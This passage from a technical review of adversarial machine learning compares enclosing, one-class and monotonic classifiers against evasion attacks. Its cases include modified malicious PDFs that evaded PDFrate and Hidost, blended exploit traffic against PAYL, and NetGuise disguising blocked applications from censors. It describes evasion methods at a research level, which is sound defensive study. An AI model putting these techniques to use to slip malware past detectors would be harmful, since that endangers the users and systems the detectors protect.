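| Contrast | 0% | 100% | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The adaptive attack fooled the 1.5C classifier every time, although the classifier had appeared completely secure against the first attack. It did force the attacker to make larger changes, by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.7 in mean squared terms, but the changes were still tiny. A mean squared change of 0.60 corresponds to a typical change of less than one grey level, which nobody would notice.

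The experiment also measured whether evading inputs imitate legitimate ones, which is rarely done. The one-class SVM trained on unprocessed photographs still flagged most of the images that had fooled the 1.5C classifier: 99% of the enlarged ones, 80% of the filtered ones and 77% of those with altered contrast. By that model's standard, most of the evading images did not resemble unprocessed photographs. Barni and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded mainly by misleading the two-class component.

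The training settings may explain why the combiner accepted these images. For two of the three tasks, the one-class SVM could leave up to 12.5% of its unprocessed training photographs outside its region, while the combiner could leave out only about 0.1%. The combiner therefore had to accept some score combinations in which the one-class SVM flagged the image. The combiner's γ was also very small, as in the earlier example of a ball of scores. The attacker could then use the space between the tight one-class region and the looser 1.5C region.

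A designer could close this space by also rejecting everything the one-class SVM flags, but that would bring back its false alarms. The one-class SVM also performed poorly on images that had undergone ordinary processing. When Barni and colleagues saved images as JPEGs at a quality setting of 85, it detected enlargement with 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the 1.5C classifier and 90% for the two-class SVM. Photographs are often compressed, so a detector that performs poorly on compressed images would be hard to use.

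### A neural network version for network traffic

Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Employing Deep Ensemble Learning for Improving the Security of Computer Networks*, replaced the SVMs with neural networks. Their system, SPRITZ-1.5C, combines a two-class network with two autoencoders, one trained on legitimate traffic and one on malicious traffic. An autoencoder compresses an input and then tries to reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as a one-class score.

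However, SPRITZ-1.5C doesn't use these errors. Its final network is a two-class classifier trained on legitimate and malicious examples. It receives the autoencoders' compressed versions of the input, along with features from the other two-class network. So nothing in the design makes the legitimate region closed, even though Nowroozi and colleagues attribute the system's security to closed one-class regions.

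They tested it on two data sets, including N-BaIoT, which contains normal and malicious traffic from nine internet-connected devices. Without an attack, the combined network classified every test example in both data sets correctly, according to the study's 2022 preprint. On N-BaIoT, I-FGSM, an attack that repeatedly takes small steps along the gradient, fooled the two-class network 99% of the time. The same altered examples never fooled the combined network.

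That drop from 0.99 to 0.00 is the study's main result, but the attack was not adaptive, because Nowroozi and colleagues had designed these examples against the two-class network alone. When they attacked the combined network directly, I-FGSM still failed, as did four of the other seven attacks on N-BaIoT, but the L-BFGS attack succeeded 40% of the time and C&W about 30%. On the second data set, three attacks succeeded about 20% of the time. It is unclear how much the attacker knew, because the paper describes the setting as perfect knowledge in one place and black-box in another.

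Nowroozi and colleagues call the system secure because every direct attack succeeded less than half the time. That threshold is far too lenient when an intruder can try repeatedly. The success rates may also underestimate the system's vulnerability. L-BFGS and C&W look for the smallest change that works, with no fixed limit on its size. The simulated attacker could alter every value in the input, and could therefore turn any malicious example into a copy of a legitimate one that the network accepts. A working change always existed, so the 60% to 70% of these attacks that failed did so because the search didn't find it.

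### Recent adaptive attacks on one-class detectors

*Learning to Verify* (2026) points out that a detector can withstand attacks on the classifier it protects but fail once the attacker includes the detector's score in the search. Recent work on one-class image detectors gives some idea of how large the difference can be. These detectors learn from normal images and give other images an anomaly score.

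The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal image, so guessing gives 50%. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares ten detectors under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Under attack, the seven detectors without robust training scored between 0.7% and 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, which means they usually rated anomalies as more normal than normal images.

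Training for robustness helped, but not reliably. Three detectors trained this way scored 2.0%, 26.9% and 29.6% on CIFAR-10, still worse than guessing. On handwritten digits, the same three scored 28.6%, 66.2% and 77.3%. According to *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025), the detector that scored 26.9% and 66.2% learns a signed distance function and uses it as a normality score. This explicit measure of distance from the normal data was not enough to protect it on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

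*RODEO* (2025) describes a detector that also learns from examples outside the normal class, much like a 1.5C classifier. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.4% without an attack to 69.3% under AutoAttack. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a detector for industrial defects. Its score on one data set fell from 97.7% to 67.1% under an attack that accounted for every component of the defence. On most measures, this attack lowered the score by 5 to 10 points more than a standard gradient attack did.

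These results contradict the general claim by Barni and colleagues and by Nowroozi and colleagues that one-class classifiers are inherently more robust. The results apply only partly to malware, because an attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly but can't change a program so freely. One-class malware detectors also have trouble without evasion attacks. *Enhanced Consistency Bi-directional GAN (CBiGAN) for Malware Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that traditional one-class models often fail to capture the complexity of modern malware. Autoencoders trained on varied files can have the opposite problem and reconstruct malicious files too well to detect them.

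### The objection that imitation makes recovery harder

These tests concern whether an attack gets through, while *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) focuses more on what the defender can do afterwards. If successful attacks fall in a blind spot, the defender can spot them as unusual, label them and retrain the classifier to flag that region. If they look like legitimate inputs, they are harder to find, and a retrained classifier will either miss them or flag legitimate inputs too. The defender then needs new features and new training data. Sethi and colleagues argue that enclosure can be a bad long-term strategy because it forces every successful attack to resemble the legitimate data.

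They illustrate this with a set of yes-or-no features. The training data has one legitimate example, with "yes" for every feature, and one malicious example, with "no" for every feature. With ten features, a classifier that checks just one accepts half of all random inputs, and an accepted input has only a 1 in 512 chance of matching the legitimate example. A classifier that checks all ten accepts only 1 in 1,024 random inputs, but any input it accepts is identical to the legitimate example.

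A random attempt has the same 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an exact copy in both cases, but the enclosing classifier blocks the other ways of getting through. The objection therefore applies mainly to attackers who keep trying until they succeed, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average against the enclosing classifier instead of two.

Sethi and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows only whether the classifier accepts each input. The attacker submits probes and generates new inputs from the ones that are accepted. The table compares a one-class SVM with a two-class SVM on artificial data and on mouse movements recorded to distinguish people from bots. "Overlap" is the share of attack inputs that a separate one-class SVM, trained on the legitimate data, classifies as legitimate. "Detectable" is the share of successful attacks that cause strong disagreement among classifiers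 trained on different subsets of the features, a sign that the attacker has imitated only some of the features.

| Data | Classifier | Attacks accepted | Overlap | Detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 features | One-class | 56% | 67% | 0% |
| | Two-class | 89% | 0% | 85% |
| Artificial, 10 features | One-class | 4% | 67% | 0% |
| | Two-class | 99% | 10% | 28% |
| Mouse movements, 26 features | One-class | 88% | 23% | 0% |
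| | Two-class | 99% | 1% | 14% |

The one-class SVM let fewer attacks through, but the attacks overlapped much more with legitimate data, and none of the successful ones were detectable in this sense. This supports the first half of the imitation claim, that a tight boundary pushes attackers towards legitimate inputs. However, the measure of overlap somewhat exaggerates the effect because it uses the same type of model as the one-class defender, and inputs that get past one such model tend to get past another.

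The number of overlapping attacks matters as well as their share. If the overlap figures refer to accepted attacks, about three out of 100 attempts on the ten-feature data got past the one-class SVM and overlapped with legitimate data, compared with about ten for the two-class SVM. On the other two data sets, the one-class SVM accepted more overlapping attacks than the two-class SVM, at about 38 compared with none and 20 compared with one. Enclosure therefore doesn't always leave the defender with more contaminated data.

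A more serious limitation is that the simulated attacker had no specific attack to carry out. Any accepted input counted as a success, even one identical to a legitimate input and therefore possibly harmless. So the simulation couldn't test the assumption behind enclosure, that malicious inputs must keep some feature that distinguishes them from legitimate ones, such as exploit code.

Attackers can choose to imitate legitimate data even when the boundary doesn't force them to. In another experiment, the attacker trained a set of classifiers on the responses to probes, then discarded any input on which they disagreed. Against an ensemble of two-class classifiers, this cut the detectable share from 28% to 1% on the ten-feature data and from 19% to 0.2% on mouse movements. On three other data sets, it fell from 62–73% to 16–22%. An open boundary therefore makes recovery easier mainly after careless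 attacks.

### Hiding features as an alternative

Sethi and colleagues propose leaving some useful features out of the deployed classifier. Attackers who probe it can't discover that these features matter, so they are unlikely to imitate them, and the defender can use them to detect attacks and retrain. When the researchers hid half of the features and reran the careful attacker, the share of detectable attacks rose on all five data sets, by an average of 28 percentage points. The classifier's accuracy on the training data fell by less than five points.

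About 99% of the attacks still got past the deployed classifier. A second classifier that used only the hidden features caught between 33% and 68% of the attacks, depending on the data set. The method therefore helps the defender recover but does almost nothing to stop the initial attack.

The defence also assumes that the attacker learns only from the classifier's responses. An attacker with their own collection of legitimate and malicious files could train a classifier on all the features and find out which ones matter. Sethi and colleagues argue that hiding a feature's importance differs from relying on secrecy, since the attacker may know that the feature exists. But the defence still fails if the attacker works out the feature's importance some other way.

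The choice between enclosure and hidden features depends largely on how much damage a single successful attack can do. A mail provider can tolerate some spam while it watches for new campaigns, so keeping a few features in reserve may be worthwhile. A company that scans attachments for malware can lose a great deal from one infected file, so it has more reason to block unusual files immediately. But when a file is blocked, the attacker learns that it was too unusual, which helps with the next attempt. A defender with enough informative features can reduce this problem by using some to enclose the legitimate class and others only to monitor what gets through.

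## Attacks that must produce working malware or network traffic

Sethi and colleagues couldn't test whether imitating legitimate inputs stops an attack from working, because their simulated attacker had no attack to carry out. To test this, researchers have to build real files or traffic and, ideally, check that they still work.

### From a feature vector to a working file

Let z be a file and φ(z) the feature vector that a detector extracts from it. The attacker needs a file z′ that still works and has g(φ(z′)) < 0. Simulated attacks usually look only for a feature vector x′ with g(x′) < 0.

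Some feature vectors don't correspond to any file. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) describes a gradient attack on a PDF detector that produced a feature vector with a file size of about −427,000 bytes and a negative version number.

Changing one feature can also change others. The same attack called for an author field that contained 11 characters but had a length of zero, and in the real file the length was 11. The attacker also had no direct control over where the first mention of a form appeared. The added material made the file longer, which moved that mention from 7% of the way through the file to less than 1%.

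Other changes stop the attack from working. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) studies Drebin, an Android malware detector that records which permissions an app requests and which restricted system functions it calls. An app that secretly sends text messages can't drop its request for permission to send them.

The size of a change is a poor predictor of whether it will break the malware. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, point out that an attacker can insert any number of instructions that do nothing, whereas deleting a single script tag may disable the malware. If the attack budget is measured as a distance between feature vectors, the first change counts as large and the second as small.

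Simulated attacks can make a detector look weaker than it is. The designers of PDFrate, an online detector of malicious PDFs, simulated an attacker who overwrites the detector's most informative features with typical legitimate values, and found that detection became much worse. Šrndić and Laskov built real PDFs to carry out this attack and found it largely ineffective. They could directly modify only five of the ten most informative features, and each change also altered other features.

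Simulations can also make a detector look too strong by ruling out changes that a real attacker could make. The 2013 PDF simulation, for example, assumed that attackers could add keywords but not remove them.

### Blending an attack into normal traffic

PAYL, the network detector that Fogla and colleagues attacked in 2006, has a decision boundary that encloses normal traffic. For each packet length, it learns the average frequency of every byte value. It then adds up how far a packet's frequencies are from those averages, giving less weight to bytes whose frequencies normally vary a lot, and flags the packet if the total exceeds a threshold.

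Fogla and colleagues trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to a university department and gave the attacker one more day of traffic to learn from. The attack used a real exploit for a flaw in Windows Media Services. At a suitable threshold, PAYL could catch every version that an existing disguising tool produced, but it gave the blended versions far lower anomaly scores.

Tightening the boundary barely helped. With the threshold set to flag 0.01% of normal packets, the attacker had to spread the attack over two packets of 730 bytes. Raising the false alarm rate a thousandfold, to 10%, only increased the number of packets needed to five.

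Part of the attack had to stay the same, including 99 bytes that trigger the flaw. Enclosure relies on attacks having a fixed part like this, but the attacker could compensate for those bytes with other bytes in the packet. A version of PAYL that counted pairs of adjacent bytes gave the attacks higher scores, but it also gave normal traffic higher scores. Its threshold therefore had to be higher, and it was only marginally better at detecting the attacks.

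The study covers one exploit, and its results are PAYL's scores for the packets, so it is stronger evidence that the packets evade PAYL than that the attack works.

In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* (2006), Fogla and Lee asked whether a program could automatically produce blended attacks for any given detector. They proved that finding the best possible match to a detector's normal profile is NP-complete, but standard solvers can find matches nearly as good. An attacker only needs a match good enough to fall below the detection threshold, so the difficulty of finding the best one offers little protection.

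### Evading PDFrate online

PDFrate is a random forest of 1,000 trees, and its score is the percentage of trees that label a file malicious. It uses 202 features, 135 of which its designers had published. Šrndić and Laskov could set 35 of the 202 freely and increase another 33, so they controlled about a third. They submitted 100 malicious PDFs to the live service, choosing files from PDFrate's training set to make evasion harder. Before modification, 97 scored 100%.

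One attack copied the feature values of legitimate files, and the other ran the 2013 gradient method, including its density term, on a substitute SVM. The median score fell to between 28% and 42% for the first attack and between 29% and 34% for the second, depending on how much the attacker knew. In five of the six combinations of attack and attacker knowledge, at least three quarters of the files scored below 50%.

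Knowing the features mattered most. An attacker who also had the training data and knew the type of classifier did only slightly better than one who knew just the features.

Imitating legitimate documents didn't interfere with the exploits. PDFrate scans a file's raw bytes without working out its structure, so it counted added material that PDF readers skip. Šrndić and Laskov acknowledge that these additions are trivial to detect for a defender who knows to look for them. A detector that read files the way a PDF reader does also wouldn't have this weakness, whatever the shape of its boundary.

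The gradient attack used an SVM with an RBF kernel as a substitute for PDFrate's random forest. It moved every file well into the region that the SVM classifies as legitimate, and Šrndić and Laskov conclude that PDFrate would very likely have missed them all if it had used this SVM. The forest did somewhat better, though perhaps only because the attacker had not optimised the files against it.

They also tested a defence that PDFrate's designers had proposed, which adds simulated attacks to the training data. It worked when the simulated attacks matched the real ones, but accuracy on the attack files fell below 10% when they didn't.

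### An automated attack on PDFrate and Hidost

Šrndić and Laskov used an online analysis service to check that the exploits in their attack files still worked. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) used a stricter test. They opened each modified PDF in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does, and counted an evasion only if the file contacted the same internet addresses as the original malware.

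Their targets were Hidost and a copy of PDFrate. Hidost is the RBF SVM that Šrndić and Laskov developed in 2013 and found surprisingly robust. It represents each PDF by the presence or absence of 6,087 structural paths, which describe how one part of the document leads to another.

The automated attack made random changes to the files and used the detector's score to choose which to keep. Unlike the attacker in the earlier simulations, it could delete and replace content as well as add it. It evaded both detectors with all 500 malicious files in the test. This took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and five for Hidost on an ordinary desktop computer.

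The figure for Hidost was too high. Tong and colleagues found a flaw in the attack software that gave the detector the wrong feature vectors. After correcting it, they repeated the attack on 100 files, and Hidost detected 16% of them. A later version, which merges similar paths to leave 961 features and was meant to be harder to evade, detected only 2%.

The 500 files came from a collection of 10,980. Most of the others were excluded because they showed no network activity in the sandbox. Hidost had also missed most of the remaining candidates before any modification, so the test covers only malware that it initially detected.

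The search needs the detector's scores, so hiding them would make it harder. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) proposes estimating progress from accept-or-reject decisions alone.

### What Hidost's failure says about nonlinear boundaries

These results contradict the idea that Hidost's nonlinearity made it robust. But Hidost was an ordinary two-class SVM, so they don't test enclosure directly.

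Measured by the kernel, the evasive files were close to the originals. When features are either 0 or 1, the squared distance between two files is the number of features that differ. The longest series of changes that Xu, Qi and Evans found against Hidost worked on 198 files and altered 23 features, adding ten and removing 13. With the γ of 0.0025 that Tong and colleagues used for their version of the detector, a file that differs from the original in 23 features still has a similarity of exp(−0.0025 × 23), or 0.94. The similarity falls below 0.01 only when about 1,840 features differ.

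The evading files were therefore close to the original malware, so closing the boundary far from the training data, as a positive b does, would not have stopped them. A defender would have needed a boundary that fitted tightly around legitimate files near the malware.

Even that might not have been enough, because the features were easy to imitate. Many of the paths that the attack added hold metadata, which ordinary PDF software writes automatically and malware authors rarely include. In one attack on PDFrate, the most influential change was an increase in the number of fonts from 0 to 70. Adding pages to that file lowered its score from 0.998 to 0.43. The detectors had learned from their training data to recognise hastily made files, and an attacker can add what those files lack without affecting the exploit.

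Tong and colleagues compared the effects of features and boundaries more directly by training two SVMs with RBF kernels on PDFrate's published features. One used the numerical values, such as the number of fonts, and detected 2% of the files from the automated attack. The other used only whether each value was zero, and detected all of them. Both SVMs had the same type of boundary, so the difference in detection came from the features.

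### Features that an attack has to keep

Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it on its own stops the malware from working. To identify these features, they deleted the parts of each malicious PDF one at a time and ran each resulting file in a sandbox. If the malware stopped working, they replaced the deleted part with a harmless one from a legitimate file and tested again. A feature counted as conserved for that file if the malware failed both times.

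Different malware depends on different features, so they also had to combine the results. They dropped a feature if the files that could do without it outnumbered the files that needed it by at least three to one.

The 2013 version of Hidost had eight conserved features out of 6,087, the later version had seven out of 961, and the version of PDFrate with yes-or-no features had four out of 135. Four of the eight in the 2013 version of Hidost concern JavaScript. The others include actions that run when the document opens and the basic structure that holds the document's pages.

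Standard statistical methods don't find these conserved features, because they select features that differ between malicious and legitimate files rather than features the malware needs. When Tong and colleagues used a common method to reduce the 2013 version of Hidost to eight features, only three were conserved. The method had to keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones.

Malware can work without some features that look essential to it. Xu, Qi and Evans found that the count of JavaScript keywords had fallen in 10,728 of the 16,985 files that evaded PDFrate, although the malware was script-based. The scripts still ran because the PDF reader didn't require the keyword. Testing files in a sandbox is therefore more reliable than judging which features the malware should need.

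### Retraining with conserved features

A designer can use conserved features to make simulated attacks more realistic. Tong and colleagues repeatedly attacked each detector, added the evading examples to its training data and retrained it. They compared three sources of examples: real files from the automated attack, feature vectors that the simulated attacker could alter freely, and feature vectors in which the conserved features stayed fixed. They then ran the automated attack on 100 other malicious files. The table shows the percentage caught by each of the four detectors, all of which are SVMs with RBF kernels.

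| Detector | No retraining | Freely altered vectors | Conserved features fixed | Real evading files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, 2013 version | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost, later version | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFrate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |
| PDFrate, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Holding seven or eight conserved features fixed made the simulated attacks much more useful for training Hidost. Retraining on freely altered vectors noticeably lowered detection at low false positive rates, and holding the conserved features fixed recovered most of that loss. The loss probably occurred because an unconstrained attacker can delete the script that makes a file dangerous. The detector then learns to flag files that resemble malware but contain nothing harmful, and some legitimate files look like that too.

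Retraining detectors on real files that evaded detection worked well against the same attack but often failed against others. In most cases, the retrained detectors caught none of the examples from MalGAN, an attack that uses neural networks to add features to malware. Detectors trained with conserved features held fixed caught all of them. However, the MalGAN examples were feature vectors, not finished files.

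Conserved features can still fail if the detector doesn't extract them properly. In one test, the attacker exploited a fault in the software that extracts PDFrate's features. This left the code in the file but made the features disappear. A detector that used only conserved features caught none of these files, while the retrained detector, which also used the other features, caught 98%.

### When no boundary can separate the classes

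No boundary can separate a malicious file from a legitimate one with the same features. If there are no conserved features, an attack can work without leaving any sign in the feature vector, so the attacker has a good chance of matching a legitimate file.

A conserved feature, one that malware needs in order to work, doesn't guarantee that the classes are separable, because legitimate files may have it too. In Tong and colleagues' data, 4% of legitimate PDFs contained JavaScript. If an attacker needs JavaScript but can change everything else, a tight boundary would force the attacker to imitate that 4% instead of legitimate PDFs in general. To block the attacker completely, the designer would have to flag all the legitimate PDFs that contain JavaScript.

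Flagging every document that contains scripts can be worthwhile if few users need them. The same approach is much less attractive for an Android detector that relies on the permission to send text messages, because many legitimate messaging apps request it. The strength of enclosure therefore depends on how many legitimate inputs share the features an attacker has to keep.

A classifier that used only the eight conserved features of the 2013 Hidost caught every file from the automated attack. But on unmodified files, with its false positive rate set to 4%, it missed 11% of the malware. Conserved features help limit what an attacker can do, but they don't contain enough information to replace the other features.

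### Classifiers that added content can't fool

In a monotonic classifier, which Incer and colleagues proposed for malware detection in 2018, raising a feature can never lower the malicious score g. If every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x, then g(x′) ≥ g(x). An attacker who can only add content therefore can't move a flagged file to the benign side of the boundary, however much they add.

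If the classifier accepts a file, it also accepts any file with less of every feature, so the legitimate region extends down to a nearly empty file and is not enclosed on all sides.

The drawback of a monotonic classifier is that it cannot treat any feature as evidence that an input is legitimate. In the toy spam filter, "meeting" and "agenda" have negative weights, which a monotonic version would have to replace with zeros. A genuine email about a prize-giving that contained "winner", "meeting" and "agenda" would then score 1.0 instead of −1.5, and the filter would flag it.

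A detector that flags every PDF containing JavaScript is a very simple monotonic classifier. On the data from Tong and colleagues, it wrongly flags 4% of legitimate files and misses 14% of malicious ones. A monotonic classifier with more features can do better, but it can't use fonts or metadata as signs of a legitimate document, and those signs helped make PDFrate and Hidost accurate.

A classifier that is monotonic in its features would still be open to attack by adding content if the added content could lower some of those features, such as averages. Adding an object to a PDF can't reduce the number of objects, but it can reduce their average length. In one of Xu, Qi and Evans's attacks on PDFrate, adding pages cut that average from about 3,200 bytes to 2,200.

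A monotonic boundary is more secure than an enclosing one when attackers can add content freely but can't remove or hide suspicious features. Such an attacker can evade an enclosing boundary by adding ordinary content until the file resembles legitimate files that share its suspicious features, but this never works against a monotonic boundary. If attackers can remove the suspicious features, the enclosing boundary may be more secure. For example, an enclosing classifier might flag a stripped-down PDF with no fonts as unusual, whereas a monotonic one is likely to accept it.

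The attacks on Hidost suggest that removing features matters in practice. Of the 2,859 evading files that Xu, Qi and Evans reported, 761 had only gained features, and a monotonic classifier that flagged the originals would have caught them all. The other 73% had lost at least one feature, so monotonicity does not guarantee that such a classifier would have caught them. These counts come from the flawed version of the software, and an attacker facing a monotonic classifier would concentrate on removing features anyway.

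### Disguising network traffic from a censor

Attackers who can only add data are more common in network traffic, where shrinking or dropping a packet can disrupt the connection. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) studies classifiers that a censor could use to block applications. The traffic is encrypted, so these classifiers rely on the size, direction and timing of the first 30 packets. Traffic from blocked applications serves as the malicious class.

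NetGuise is a neural network that disguises a blocked application as a particular allowed one. It can make packets larger or delay them, but it can't change their number, order or direction. The content arrives intact, but the packets it alters carry an average of 26% more data and take 38% more time.

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on four types of classifier without giving it access to the target classifiers. The classifiers labelled 82% of the disguised connections as the intended application, both on traffic from a virtual private network and on mobile traffic. When they sent 200 of the disguised connections through a test network, 80% still succeeded.

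Those results depend on NetGuise examining all 30 packets before it alters the first, which would require a live system to hold back the whole sequence. When NetGuise had to decide on each packet as it arrived, its success rate fell to 33% on the private network and 6% on mobile traffic. This is clearer evidence that imitation and function conflict than any in the PDF studies. The traffic has to keep flowing, so the attacker has to start disguising it before knowing what the later packets will look like.

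NetGuise's disguises could succeed without closely imitating the target traffic. When it disguised internet calls as chat, only about 35% of the packet directions matched those of the chat traffic used for comparison, yet the disguise worked 79% of the time. These classifiers choose the best fit among a few known applications without drawing a closed boundary around any of them, so they may accept traffic that doesn't closely resemble any of them. A classifier with closed boundaries might have rejected some of this traffic, but Wu and colleagues didn't test one.

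### How well the censor could adapt

Wu and colleagues also let both sides adapt. NetGuise could again examine all 30 packets. In each round, the censor retrained its classifier on the latest disguised traffic, and NetGuise then trained against the new classifier. NetGuise's success rate fell from 82.4% to 62.8% after one round and 43.5% after four. The strongest competing method had a success rate of 17.8% after the final round.

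The censor gained 20 percentage points in the first round but only three in the fourth. Wu and colleagues argue that stopping the remaining disguises would require a tighter boundary, which could block more legitimate traffic, but they didn't measure how much more. The censor trained only on disguises from the latest round, so keeping earlier ones might have improved its results.

Changing what the classifier could observe had a larger effect than retraining. The table gives the results for the private network. The F1 score measures accuracy on undisguised traffic, counting both missed and false detections.

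| Information available to the classifier | Successful disguises | F1 score without disguises |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 packets, all features | 82.4% | 97.2% |
| First 50 packets, all features | 43.6% | 98.8% |
| First 100 packets, all features | 26.1% | 97.7% |
| First 30 packets, direction and timing | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| First 30 packets, direction only | 2.7% | 41.5% |

Direction is the only feature NetGuise can't alter, so it is conserved. A classifier that used only direction was almost immune to the disguise but, like the PDF detector that used only conserved features, it was too inaccurate to be useful. Observing more packets improved security without reducing accuracy, although it delayed the decision. That result is probably too favourable to the censor, because NetGuise still altered only the first 30 packets. An attacker who knew about the longer window would try to disguise the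 later packets too.

Every disguised connection also kept its original encryption fingerprint, even when the packet sizes and timing suggested a different application. When an encrypted connection begins, the application's software sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, which can serve as a fingerprint. A censor could check whether this fingerprint fits the packet sizes and timing, but none of the four classifiers did.

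## Closed decision regions in deep image networks

The malware and traffic detectors used features that people had chosen, such as keyword counts and packet sizes, while a deep image network learns its features from the pixels. Attackers also have more freedom with images, because they don't have to keep an exploit or connection working. They can set any pixel to any value, as long as people still see the same thing in the picture.

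Most of this research concerns object recognition, which has no malicious class. The attacker starts with an image of one class, such as a dog, and looks for an adversarial example, a similar image that the network assigns to another class. Enclosure here means closing the region of every class and rejecting any image that falls outside all of them. A standard network has no reject option, so it assigns a class even to random noise.

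### Measuring the boundary around an image

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far 100 CIFAR-10 photographs are from the decision boundary, and in how many directions. They took ten images from each of the ten classes and used two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. For each design, they compared a normally trained network with one trained adversarially, meaning on attacked images with their correct labels.

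For each image x, they searched for the smallest change δ that alters the label, by solving

minimise 1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖

L is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, so the first term favors a confident mistake and the second favors a small change. A binary search sets κ. The researchers then looked for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and kept adding changes at right angles to all the earlier ones until they had 50. The search for these changes can miss smaller ones, so each distance is an upper bound on the true minimum.

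The table, calculated from their accuracy figures for ResNet-50, shows how many of the 100 images have a boundary within a given distance. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Distance | Normal training, 1st direction | Normal training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
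| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, alters each colour value by about two of its 255 levels. For every image, a change of this length can cross the normally trained network's boundary in at least ten perpendicular directions. The boundary susceptibility of these images at r = 0.5 is 100% after normal training and at least 28% after adversarial training.

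If the search were exact, nine flat boundaries, one for each rival class, would allow at most nine directions. The shortest path to a flat surface meets it at right angles, so any direction perpendicular to that path runs parallel to the surface and never reaches it. The search found 50 directions for every image, which suggests that the boundary bends around the image in many directions. Adversarial examples therefore don't seem to sit in a few isolated pockets that a designer could find and remove.

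Paiton and colleagues also tested random combinations of the directions they had found. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they combined more directions. This evidence is weaker because they counted only boundary points with valid pixel values. For the normally trained network, up to 60% of the random directions left the valid range before reaching the boundary, and the boundary is probably furthest away in those directions.

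To measure how the boundary bends, let F(x) be the correct class's score minus the rival's, so that F is zero on the boundary. If v is a direction along the boundary, with length 1, the curvature in that direction is

−vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. If the boundary were a sphere of radius R around the image, the curvature would be 1/R in every direction. A flat boundary has zero curvature, and the value is negative where the boundary bends away from the image. The principal curvatures are the values along a particular set of perpendicular directions, which includes the directions of greatest and least curvature.

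At every boundary point measured, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Near the images, the normally trained network's boundary tended to bend away on average. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it farther from the images. Architecture mattered much less. The two normally trained networks had similar distances from image to boundary, and the adversarially trained WideResNet had somewhat larger distances than the adversarially trained ResNet. The curvature results for the WideResNet come from only ten images.

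These measurements of distance and curvature do not determine whether a region is closed. The region on one side of a distant, nearly flat boundary can still be open. Testing for enclosure requires looking far from the data, as Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) did in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They altered random noise until a network was at least 90% confident that it was a particular digit. This produced unrecognisable images for both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, even though adversarial training had made the second network more robust near real digits.

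### Rejecting images far from the training data

The RBF kernel can close the regions because its similarity score fades with distance. According to *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018), Goodfellow and colleagues claimed in 2014 that RBF networks, which score an input by its distance from a set of centres, are naturally immune to adversarial examples in the sense that they assign such inputs low confidence. The 2018 paper combines an RBF network with deep layers and rejects any image too far from the centres, which makes each class's region in feature space finite and narrow.

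It reports that the combined network resisted several attacks with a small loss of accuracy. Relatively few adversarial examples transferred between this network and ordinary convolutional networks. Low transfer helps against an attacker who can only craft examples on an ordinary network, but not against one who can attack the RBF network directly.

In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) tested a similar defence on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects people show it. A pre-trained network converts each image into 4,096 features, and a separate classifier uses them to identify the object. Melis and colleagues trained one RBF SVM per object and accepted the highest score only if it was positive. Otherwise the robot could reject the image and ask a person what the object was. A positive score here favours the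 object, so the constant b must be negative for the region to close.

They distinguished two kinds of adversarial example. Blind-spot examples have features far from those of any training image, so a better classifier can reject them. Indistinguishable examples have the same features as real images of another class, so detecting them requires different features.

The experiments used 28 objects, and a smaller set of seven, with 100 training and 100 test images per object. As the attack budget grew, the linear SVM and the ordinary RBF SVM lost accuracy at about the same rate. The RBF SVM with rejection kept more of its accuracy in most cases. Its performance improved at small budgets, probably because slightly altered images landed in empty parts of the feature space. At larger budgets, the attack moved the images' features close to those of another object, and the classifier accepted them.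 Raising the rejection threshold improved security considerably but made the robot reject more unaltered images.

Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, tried to detect adversarial images that match another class in the last layer by also using features from earlier layers, which may still be unusual. They trained an RBF SVM on the features from each of three layers and used a fourth to combine their scores. The system rejects an image if its highest combined score does not exceed a threshold θ, which they set to reject 10% of unaltered images.

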